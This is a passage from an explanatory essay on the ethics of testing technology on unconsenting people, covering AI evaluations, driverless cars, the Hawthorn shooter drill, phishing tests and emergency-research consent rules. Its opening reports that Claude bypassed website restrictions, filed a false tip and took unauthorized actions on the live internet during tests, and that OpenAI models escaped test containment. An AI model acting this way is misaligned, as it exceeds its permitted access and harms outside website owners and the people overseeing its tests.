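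This is a good argument for testing, but it does not justify exposing outsiders in the hacking tests. Neither company wanted its models to contact real organizations, so the contact was not a deliberate trade-off for a more realistic measurement. Anthropic writes that running a model without its usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Realism is a better argument for tests of web browsing. Real websites have broken pages, confusing instructions and dead ends that a tidy copy may lack. Anthropic says most of the behavior in its October report involved Claude working around a restriction when it could not complete a task and should have stopped. An evaluation in which every page works would give a model few chances to do that.

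In July Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to weigh the realism that internet access provides against the risks. It suggested that "the field" would benefit, presumably meaning AI developers and researchers. It did not propose a way for website owners to take part, although they carry much of the risk.

A company can get some of the realism without the risk by letting a model read live pages but blocking anything it tries to send, or by asking a website's owner for permission first. If Anthropic had blocked the submission in Philadelphia, it would still have learned that Claude was willing to file a false tip. Blocks can fail, as the escape of OpenAI's models in July showed, so someone also needs to watch the test as it runs.

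The problem also arose in a government test. Axios reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

### The suspension of live web access

In October 2026 Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company also said it was changing Claude's training to make it less likely to bypass site limits. By early December Anthropic did not appear to have announced that it had restored access, or what would have to change first.

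The suspension protects website owners from Anthropic's internal evaluations, but customers can still send Claude to the same sites. If some faults show up only on live sites, Anthropic may now miss them before release and learn of them from customers' use, when far more people are running the model and the company may find it harder to see what went wrong. That is a reason to resume live testing in some form, but Anthropic could first require that staff watch each test and that the model cannot submit anything without the site owner's permission.

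## Driverless cars tested on public roads

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a driverless car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing her bicycle across the road. Herzberg was a bystander, like the organizations whose systems AI models reached in 2026 during hacking tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies had meant to keep their tests away from outsiders, but Uber deliberately tested an unfinished system around the public, because a car can't carry passengers safely until it can handle other people on the road.

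### Uber in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving software and employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

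The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if that would only soften a crash, and relied on Vasquez to brake instead. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned both off whenever its software was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the safety drivers, but Uber rarely checked whether they were following the rules. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually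 works. A company that relies on a person to catch rare failures has to plan for this tendency, but Uber did not do so adequately.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but Uber had decided to have her work alone and to turn off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

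Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. The family avoided a long lawsuit, but no court decided what Uber owed them, and later victims cannot use the amount as a guide. The family could not have used the NTSB's accident report in a suit for damages, because federal law bars it as evidence.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring the operators' attention in real time and made the Volvo's own safety systems available while Uber's software was driving. It could have taken all these precautions before the crash.

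### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless car and fled. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was carrying passengers without safety drivers. The car braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

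Even a careful driver might not have avoided the first impact, but a human driver would probably have realized that someone was under the car. Cruise had programmed the car to move out of traffic after a collision because that is usually sensible.

Cruise told reporters about the first impact but not about the dragging. When its staff met regulators the next day, they tried to show the full video but did not say anything about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that internet problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing the whole video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

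California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise soon stopped driverless trips nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to a state commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, both for failing to report fully. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. All three penalties were for Cruise's reporting, not for the injury. The injured woman reached a separate settlement, which press reports put at $8 million to $12 million. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

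The DMV could judge whether Cruise's cars were safe enough to stay on the road only if Cruise reported what the cars had done. Cruise left out the dragging, which kept other pedestrians exposed to the same fault for longer.

### Waymo's freeway suspensions

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has by far the best safety record of the three, but its software has also handled some situations badly. In November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

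On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars' repeated entries into work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps, but these had not solved the problem. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five operating areas where it offered them. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second freeway halt in California that year.

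By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026). Federal investigators had opened inquiries earlier in the year after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica. The NTSB said the student had reported minor injuries.

### Where the 82 percent comes from

In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes over 271 million driverless miles. These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have been in about 1,025.

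To compare driverless cars with human drivers, researchers count the crashes that driverless companies must report to NHTSA. They then calculate a human crash rate from police reports and estimates of how far people drive. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* explains that they match the human figures to the types of vehicle and road Waymo uses and the places where it operates. Multiplying the human rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

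Independent researchers have also found that Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception.

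The comparison can still be misleading. Waymo has used human benchmarks for surface streets, so its results are poor evidence about freeways, where the DMV found the hazard. The comparison also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, so a car that enters a work zone and happens to miss everyone adds to Waymo's mileage but not to its crash count.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Many people never tell the police about minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are and Waymo look worse by comparison. Researchers can correct for this, but only by estimating how many crashes go unreported. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that crash data on driverless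 cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

These problems make the exact percentage uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this wide on city streets. Bystanders seem to have benefited as well as passengers. Quartz (2026) reported that over 220 million miles through March 2026, crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent less common than with human drivers. It also reported that the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, so the results may not carry over to other places.

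### How many miles would prove safety

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), then both at the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *p* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the cars are no worse than humans, *n* must be large enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death:

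n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles, assuming no deaths. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

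Waymo's fleet has now driven almost 275 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Waymo was not to blame, but a count of fatal crashes that ignores fault has to include this one. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argued that over the 96 million miles Waymo had then driven with passengers, luck alone could produce no deaths or several.

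Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They called for other testing methods and for rules that can change as evidence comes in. A regulator that required road-test proof of a low death rate before letting anyone ride would in effect ban the cars.

### The case for starting early

People also die when driverless cars are banned or held back until they are almost perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Kalra and her colleague David Groves that compares early and late release. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. They improve with experience until they are about 90 percent safer in 2035, and they save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until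 they are nearly perfect in 2040. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

Kalra and Groves estimate that releasing driverless cars early, rather than waiting for them to improve further, could save more than half a million lives. They examined 500 scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, improvement and the safety of ordinary cars. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the near term in most. The cars improve through exposure to varied roads, weather and behavior, so keeping the fleet small slows their improvement. Meanwhile, people continue to die in ordinary crashes, which killed more than 37,000 in the United States in 2016.

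The model assumes that the cars are already safer than the average human driver when they go on sale, which its supporters can easily overlook. It therefore supports releasing cars that drive slightly better than people, but not testing cars that may drive worse. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra thought the right moment for release probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, partly because public anger over a crash could halt the whole industry. RAND also disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless-car company, and said this had no influence on the research.

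Kalra and Groves add up lives across the whole country over half a century, but people killed while the cars are still improving, as Herzberg was, do not benefit when the cars later become safer.

If the cars are 10 percent safer from the start, this objection is much weaker. Some people would die who would otherwise have lived, but fewer would die overall, and most people's risk would fall from the first day. The release could still be unfair if it lowered the average risk but shifted danger from one group to another. For example, a car might protect its passengers very well but be worse than a human driver at noticing someone crossing a dark road. An early release is therefore much easier to defend if the risk does not rise for pedestrians, cyclists or road workers, with each group measured separately.

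Uber's test did not meet even the 10 percent assumption. The company employed Vasquez because it expected its software to fail. Early testing of such a car is justifiable only if the safety driver, backup brakes and choice of route together keep the danger to bystanders no higher than in ordinary traffic, and Uber had weakened the first two of these safeguards.

### Principles from medical research

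People on both sides of this dispute draw comparisons with medicine. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, presented two examples in December 2025. A neurosurgeon had written in The New York Times that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that driverless cars had reached this point. A writer who had published a book on driverless cars replied, in effect, that regulators would have halted a drug trial that had caused so many deaths.

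That reply leaves out how drug trials work. Patients die in many cancer trials, and the people monitoring them check whether more die with the new drug than without it. But unlike a pedestrian crossing a street, a patient in a cancer trial has agreed to take part and has an illness that the drug may treat.

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) argue that technologies that pose significant risks to people's health should follow three rules that already govern medical research. They do not ask for randomized trials of driverless cars or lengthy testing before release.

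Millar and Heppner's first principle is informed consent, including a meaningful chance to opt out. The second is the standard of care, which in medicine means that trial patients should not lose an effective treatment so that researchers can test a new one. They regard the Volvo's automatic braking as the standard of care in Tempe, and Uber took that protection away from everyone on the road. The third is reporting adverse events, meaning harm that may be connected to the product. Companies would publish these reports, and regulators could halt a test once the harm passed an agreed limit.

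The second principle is the most convincing. Uber did not have a good enough reason to test without the Volvo's own braking system as a backup. It said it had turned the system off to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", and two braking systems may well interfere with each other, but Uber got them to work together after Herzberg's death. The principle is harder to apply to a Waymo car, which has no human driver. The natural standard there is a competent human driver, and Waymo appears to meet it on city streets but not around freeway work zones.

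Cruise's conduct supports the third principle, though it also shows that a duty to report works only if companies report honestly. Millar and Heppner cite 736 crashes and 17 deaths since 2019 involving Tesla's driver-assistance features, some of which the company labels "beta", or unfinished. Without data on how far people drove with these features on, these totals can't show whether the features made driving more dangerous. The "beta" label does show that Tesla was asking ordinary customers, with no formal training, to do a job that Uber at least gave to paid staff.

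### Can a pedestrian consent?

Informed consent is the hardest principle to apply to road tests. A passenger can read a warning and decline to get in, but a pedestrian would have to recognize the car, know what might go wrong with it and have another way to get where she was going. Signs on the cars and public notices about test routes would help people stay alert, but someone who lives or works on a test route cannot realistically opt out. Millar and Heppner do not explain how a company could make that possible.

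Pedestrians do not consent to the human drivers around them either. A teenager with a learner's permit endangers strangers who never agreed to the risk. Most people accept this because the state sets conditions, such as supervision and a driving test, and because nearly everyone benefits from letting people learn to drive. A permit for driverless cars could be justified in the same way if officials examined the danger before granting it and could withdraw it quickly.

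When Herzberg died, Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and it still had none when the NTSB finished its investigation 20 months later. The NTSB recommended that companies submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and that a group of experts assess the plan before the state issued a permit.

California required permits for driverless cars and used them to stop Cruise and restrict Waymo, but the people most exposed to the cars had little say in granting the permits. In August 2023, a state commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless services throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials had objected that the cars were obstructing firefighters. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged an injured woman. A bill to give California's cities more power over driverless cars failed in 2024.

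Residents cannot give or withdraw even this collective consent if they don't know about the danger. The DMV issued its order against Waymo on November 11, 2026, but the public did not learn of it until November 17, according to Technopolis News. The delay may not have endangered anyone, because the order removed the cars from the freeways in the meantime. But road workers in particular had an interest in knowing about the order.

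A local vote would give residents more control than a decision by a state agency, and it would force companies to explain the risks to them. But frightened voters might keep out cars that injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, or people who mostly ride in cars might accept a risk that falls mainly on people who walk. Children and visitors would have no vote. Herzberg was reportedly homeless, and people in her position are among the most likely to be walking beside a fast road at night and among the least likely to vote.

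A permit or a vote can give a government legitimate authority to allow a risk, as it does with learner drivers, but neither is the individual consent that medical researchers seek. The company still owes bystanders working safeguards, an honest account of any crash, and compensation if a crash injures them. Compensation need not depend on proving negligence, as no-fault schemes in other fields show.

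## The unannounced shooter drill at Hawthorn Center

On the morning of December 21, 2022, a clerk at a psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit announced over the loudspeakers that two armed men were in the building. It was a drill, but almost nobody inside knew that, and neither did the police. The drill harmed people because they believed the announcement, whereas the danger to bystanders from driverless cars was that the software might fail.

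### What happened

The Hawthorn Center treated children with emotional, mood and thought disorders. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services ran it and usually warned staff and local police before a shooter drill, according to Security Management's *Legal Report* (2024). Most of the staff had no warning of this drill.

According to Law&Crime's *Michigan agrees to pay $13 million over active shooter drill*, the employees and parents who later sued alleged that the hospital's director had told the clerk to sound genuinely afraid. Their attorney, Robin Wagner, said in ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* that the clerk had asked whether the drill was a good idea but "was ordered to do this", and that the fear in her voice "sounded so real". A second announcement mentioned AR-15 rifles and shots fired.

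Two unarmed people played the intruders. They were to roam the floors and check that staff had locked the doors and everyone was secure, according to HealthExec's *Surprise active shooter drill at children’s psychiatric hospital*. Brandon Woodruff, a Black employee whom managers had told to walk through the building, later sued. "I know I'm the one that almost got killed," he said in ClickOnDetroit's *Emails give insight into response after active shooter drill* (2023). A department official wrote in an internal email that the scripted announcement had "racial overtones".

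According to the plaintiffs, nearly 200 workers and 50 patients barricaded themselves in windowless rooms. Staff armed themselves and the children with whatever they could find, including hairbrushes. An 11-year-old boy with autism got soap and shampoo to defend himself.

Northville Township police received several emergency calls at 10:29 a.m., according to ClickOnDetroit's *Unannounced ‘active shooter’ drill at psychiatric hospital sparks panic in Northville Township* (2022). Twenty-two officers from four forces rushed to the hospital with tactical weapons and heavy gear, believing someone had fired shots. In front of the building, they met two people who said they were employees and this was a drill. The officers made them stay on the ground until they could confirm it. ClickOnDetroit's *Gun was visible in employee’s car during ‘active shooter’ drill* (2023) reported that a search of unlocked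 cars also turned up a real gun, in plain view in an employee's vehicle.

The drill had therefore brought armed officers who expected a gunman to a building where two people were pretending to be gunmen, and one mistake could have killed someone. Calling the police beforehand would have removed most of this danger without changing how the people inside the hospital reacted.

The director apologized to the staff by email that afternoon, so they at least got a prompt explanation, unlike Facebook's users. The department also offered employees stress counseling. But its internal investigation found "not enough evidence" that any Hawthorn employee had violated a work rule or policy. This finding is hard to reconcile with the department's earlier statement that its procedures require staff to notify local emergency responders of drills.

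### How the $13 million was divided

Six employees and the parents of two patients filed the first lawsuit in April 2023, and four more suits followed. The plaintiffs argued that the drill had violated Michigan's constitution, including its bans on unreasonable seizure and cruel and unusual punishment. They alleged that many of the children had regressed severely or harmed themselves afterwards. Mediation began almost immediately, and the state agreed to pay $13 million without admitting wrongdoing. A judge approved the settlement in October 2024, the Associated Press reported.

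| Who received it | Amount | How they shared it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 children | $2.89 million | Equal shares of about $57,000 |
| About 110 staff | $5.78 million | At least $5,000 each, with more for those who were more traumatized |
| Lawyers and administrators | $4.33 million | More than $3 million of it to the lawyers |

The $5,000 minimum comes from the claims-listing site Claim Depot. To set the larger payments, two doctors from Boston College examined staff members and reported how badly the drill had affected each one. Ninety employees were due to receive an average of more than $50,000, and two dozen others were due smaller amounts. A legal team holds the children's money and releases it for medical bills and care.

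Scaling payments by a trauma score gives more money to the people who suffered most, but it requires them to recount the event to a stranger. One employee told ClickOnDetroit that every mention of the drill was "like reliving the event". The children received equal shares, which spared them an examination but gave a child who had begun to self-harm no more than one who recovered within days.

The money did not satisfy some families. The man who planned the drill still worked for the state, and David Horein, the father of the boy with the soap and shampoo, told ClickOnDetroit that he wished the state would "come out and say that they were actually wrong".

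The people at Hawthorn at least knew what had happened to them, when, and on whose orders, unlike most people harmed by a live test. A ChatGPT user who received a worse version of the chatbot in an A/B test would have trouble proving any of this.

### Whether realism helps people prepare

There is a reasonable case for unannounced drills. People who know a drill is coming can lock their doors in advance and stay calm, so their behavior may be a poor guide to what they would do in a real attack. A hospital that discovers its weaknesses in a drill can fix them before anyone dies. But the department does not appear to have published anything it learned about Hawthorn's readiness. The main improvement it announced was to its process for training staff and running drills.

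The best evidence on whether realism helps comes from schools. About 95 percent of American public schools hold shooter drills. Congress asked for a study of their effects on mental health, and a committee of 14 experts published the results in the National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025). Congress had not asked the committee whether the drills save lives or whether schools should stop holding them. The committee also left out studies of hospitals, so its findings apply to Hawthorn only by analogy.

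The committee found only around two dozen studies, and one research team in central New York had produced more than a third of them. Only one study, with 74 children, had a control group. Children who had a short training session and a drill felt no less safe at school than the control group, but a study this small could have detected only a fairly large effect.

The other studies had mixed results. After training and drills, students generally said they knew better what to do, but in three of the four studies that measured how safe they felt at school, they also felt less safe. In one survey of about 10,000 students, fear of being harmed fell after two drills, while high schoolers in a smaller survey felt more at risk after one drill. In a national survey of teachers, 47 percent said drills made them feel more prepared, and 50 percent said drills made no difference.

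Practice teaches people the routine. In one large urban district, observers checked whether classrooms locked the door, turned off the lights, stayed out of sight and ignored a knock. Before any training, 28 percent of classrooms did all four. The figure rose to 54 percent after one training session and 81 percent after four drills, then stayed at about that level through the fourth year without further formal training. The schools achieved most of what a drill is for without making anyone believe there was a gunman in the building.

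Nobody has directly compared realistic drills with calm ones. The National Academies nonetheless reject the idea that frightening people prepares them better, calling it an "erroneous assumption". Their main reason is that people learn poorly when they are very anxious. They also relied on teachers' accounts, injury reports and broad agreement among professional bodies. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, but deliberately terrifying children for an experiment would be hard to justify.

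The argument about learning does not fully answer someone who wants a drill to measure people's reactions, as the Hawthorn organizers apparently did when they sent people to check the doors. Fear makes such a test more realistic, but much of what the organizers wanted to check does not depend on it. An inspector can find out on an ordinary day whether a door locks and whether staff know where to take patients. Only a convincing deception can reveal how people behave when they think they are about to die, and a hospital could do little with that knowledge that would justify deceiving them.

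The committee recommends that states ban deception and highly realistic simulations from school drills and require schools to announce all drills to students, staff and parents beforehand. It accepts realistic exercises for police and other emergency workers if they take place outside school hours and without students. School employees may take part if they volunteer. *What Schools Should Do—and Avoid—When Planning Active Shooter Drills* (Blad, 2025) reports that at least 37 states require drills and at least six prohibit realistic simulations.

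Guidance differs somewhat on how much notice people need. The US Department of Education allows schools to tell people that a drill is coming without giving the exact time, which preserves some of the surprise. The committee does not favor this practice, but says that if a school does it, organizers must state explicitly at the start of the drill that it is not a real emergency.

Announced drills can also cause distress. Some students became upset when staff rattled door handles to test the locks, even though they were expecting it. *Drills or Distress?* (Temple, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2,033 students and found that girls, and students with a disability, probable anxiety or suicidal thoughts, were more likely to be anxious after a drill. Many of Hawthorn's patients would have belonged to at least one of these groups. Jeff Temple, who led that study and sat on the National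 Academies' committee, still described drills to K-12 Dive as "a necessary reality".

### What social media posts showed about school drills

The largest data set on the subject comes from a partnership between the Georgia Institute of Technology and Everytown, an organization that campaigns for gun control and has criticized school shooter drills. Everytown therefore had an interest in finding harm, though that does not make the results wrong.

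The researchers asked volunteers at a gun violence prevention group for the dates of drills at schools they knew. They collected 27.8 million Twitter and Reddit posts connected with 114 schools in 33 states, covering the 90 days before and after each drill. The posts came from followers of the schools' Twitter accounts, Twitter users in the schools' districts and local Reddit communities. The researchers trained software on Reddit's mental-health forums and used it to classify whether each post expressed stress, anxiety or depression.

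The share of posts expressing stress or anxiety rose from 28.1 percent before the drills to 39.9 percent after them, an increase of 42 percent. The share expressing depression rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, an increase of 39 percent. A comparison sample of about 27 million Twitter posts from elsewhere showed almost no change. To check whether mass shootings could explain the result, the researchers removed every school in a state that had one during the study, and both increases fell to about 30 percent.

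These changes are surprisingly large for a drill at one school, because many of the posts came from people who lived nearby and may not have known about it. The random Twitter users were also a weak control group because they differ from school communities in many ways. Similar schools that held no drill would have made a better comparison. The volunteers may have been more likely to remember drills that had upset people.

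The Hill's *Study links active shooter drills in schools to increased depression and anxiety* described the findings as increases in anxiety and depression "among students, teachers and parents", but the researchers measured language in social media posts and diagnosed nobody. The study could include few young children, since Twitter does not allow users under 13. It is some evidence that drills distress communities. But because the researchers did not record what kind of drill each school held, it cannot show whether realistic drills are worse than calm ones, which matters most for judging Hawthorn.

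### A milder deception: simulated phishing

Many employers regularly deceive their staff with fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals send to steal passwords. Anyone who clicks the link usually sees a page explaining the mistake. The practice shows what a surprise test can achieve when being fooled does people very little harm.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organization randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Over eight months in 2023, it sent each employee about one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from ten different messages. Control group members who clicked a link saw only an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing.

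The training barely worked, as the trained groups' average failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds. The wording of the email mattered far more. 1.8 percent of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

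The experiment had to be secret, because employees would have looked out for each fake email if the organization had announced it, and the click rates would have meant little. The findings were also useful, since they suggested that a common and expensive form of training does little good. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study at another company, may explain the small benefit. It traced the value of such training to the regular reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the lessons.

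UC San Diego Health's employees knew that their employer sent fake phishing emails, though not when, and that their results would not affect their jobs. So they had the general notice that the Department of Education allows for school drills. But the only debriefing was the training page, so employees in the control group who saw an error message may never have learned that they had failed a test. The university's review board decided that the work did not count as research on human subjects, because the data already existed and were anonymous. Cornell had also found no need to review Hancock's work on Facebook's experiment.

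Ho and colleagues note that earlier studies had linked simulated phishing to stress and to fatigue from too many warnings, though in other studies employees liked the exercises. These harms are small compared with those at Hawthorn, where armed officers responded to the drill. An employee who falls for a fake email usually loses a few seconds.

### Unannounced drills on an AI service

None of this research concerns AI services, so any lesson for them is an inference. An AI company might want to stage a failure to learn whether its users could cope with a real one. It could take a chatbot offline for an hour, announce a shutdown it did not intend to carry out, or have someone pose as a suicidal user to see how its staff respond. Software engineers already deliberately introduce faults into running systems for similar reasons.

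There was no gunman at Hawthorn, but a staged outage really does take the chatbot away, so it affects users just as an unplanned one would. According to OpenAI, 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each had one such conversation and these were spread evenly through the week, there would be about 7,000 an hour. A one-hour outage for 1 percent of users would then affect about 70 of these conversations. Some of those people might be better off calling a friend, but the company could not know which.

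A false shutdown notice would be closer to the Hawthorn drill, since its effect would depend entirely on people believing it. Until the company told them the truth, users could feel the same grief as people who really lose an AI companion. Afterwards, they might ignore a real notice and lose the chance to save their conversations or find a replacement.

The greatest danger may be to people outside the service. If a company's staff or software can alert a parent, a crisis line or the police, someone posing as a user in danger could set off a real emergency response. The company cannot count on every recipient having a filter like the one that stopped Claude's false tip in Philadelphia. A crisis worker also can't help real patients while talking to someone who is pretending to need help.

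The company could avoid much of this by warning outside responders and giving them a way to check whether an alert is part of a drill. As at Hawthorn, this would not change how the people being tested behave. The company could also tell users that it holds occasional drills without saying when, as employers do with phishing tests. When a staged outage begins, it could immediately label the outage as a drill on the screen. The label would make the drill less useful for measuring panic, but the company would still learn whether a clinic that relies on its software has a working backup.

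General notice is not enough for users who would be badly hurt by a drill. Hawthorn's managers knew that every child in the building was a psychiatric patient and could have excluded them all. An AI company often does not know which of its users are ill, very young or dependent on the service, so it cannot reliably exclude them. It would be safer to hold the drill with employees and adult volunteers, or with business customers who have agreed to take part and told their own staff.

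## Rules for testing on people in emergency medicine and EU law

Someone bleeding to death after a car crash cannot read a consent form. If doctors could test treatments only on people who had agreed, they would know little about how to save such patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created a "narrow exception" to informed consent for such cases. The European Union has since written rules for testing some AI systems on the public. Both sets of rules require much more than OpenAI required of itself when it tested changes on ChatGPT users in 2025.

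### The US exception for emergency research

*Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the conditions. An institutional review board must find that a trial meets all of them, and a doctor with no other role in the trial must agree.

The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, and the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The trial must also be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective.

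Consent must be impossible to get in time under three conditions: the patients are too ill to give it, doctors must act before they can get it from a legal representative, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand. A trial of a treatment for complications of planned surgery would probably not meet the third condition, because surgeons could ask their patients in advance.

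Taking part must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit. Animal and other earlier studies must support that prospect, and the risks must be reasonable compared with those of the patients' condition and of standard treatment. Researchers therefore can't use an unconscious person only to learn something that will help others.

The researchers must determine how soon a patient needs the treatment for it to work, and commit to using that time to look for a representative who can consent. If they cannot find one, they must try to reach a family member, who may object.

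Before the trial starts, the researchers or the review board must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. The review board takes their views into account, but the representatives do not vote on the trial. The researchers must also publicly disclose their plans, the risks and the expected benefits beforehand, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data during the trial.

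Researchers must tell patients about the trial, and about their right to leave it without penalty, as soon as feasible. If a patient is still incapacitated, the researchers must give this information to a representative or relative. If the patient dies before the researchers reach anyone, the researchers must still tell the family if they can.

The rule is also meant to stop a company from seeking out a lenient board. A board that rejects a trial must explain why in writing, and the company must pass the explanation to the FDA and to other boards considering the same trial or a similar one.

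### The PolyHeme trial

The best-known dispute over the exception concerns PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from the hemoglobin in expired donated blood. Ambulances generally do not carry blood, partly because it must match the patient's type. PolyHeme suited every blood type, so crews could have given it at the roadside. Agres reports in *Controversial blood trial continues* that the FDA approved the trial in March 2003.

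Ambulance crews randomly gave patients in hemorrhagic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure from blood loss, either the blood substitute PolyHeme or salt water. Salt water replaces lost fluid but does not carry oxygen. At the hospital, the control group received blood as usual, while the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme instead, receiving up to six units over as long as 12 hours. Staff tried to get consent once a patient arrived, but patients stayed in the trial unless they or their representatives withdrew.

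The trial enrolled 714 patients at 29 urban trauma centers. Within 30 days, 13.4 percent of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6 percent of the control group. Among patients treated according to the trial's plan, 11.1 percent of the PolyHeme group and 9.3 percent of the control group died. Chance could explain both differences, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial increase in deaths. Imaging Technology News gave an upper limit of 6.29 percentage points for the increase in the second comparison. Serious complications occurred in 40 percent of the PolyHeme group and 35 percent of the control group, a difference that chance could also explain.

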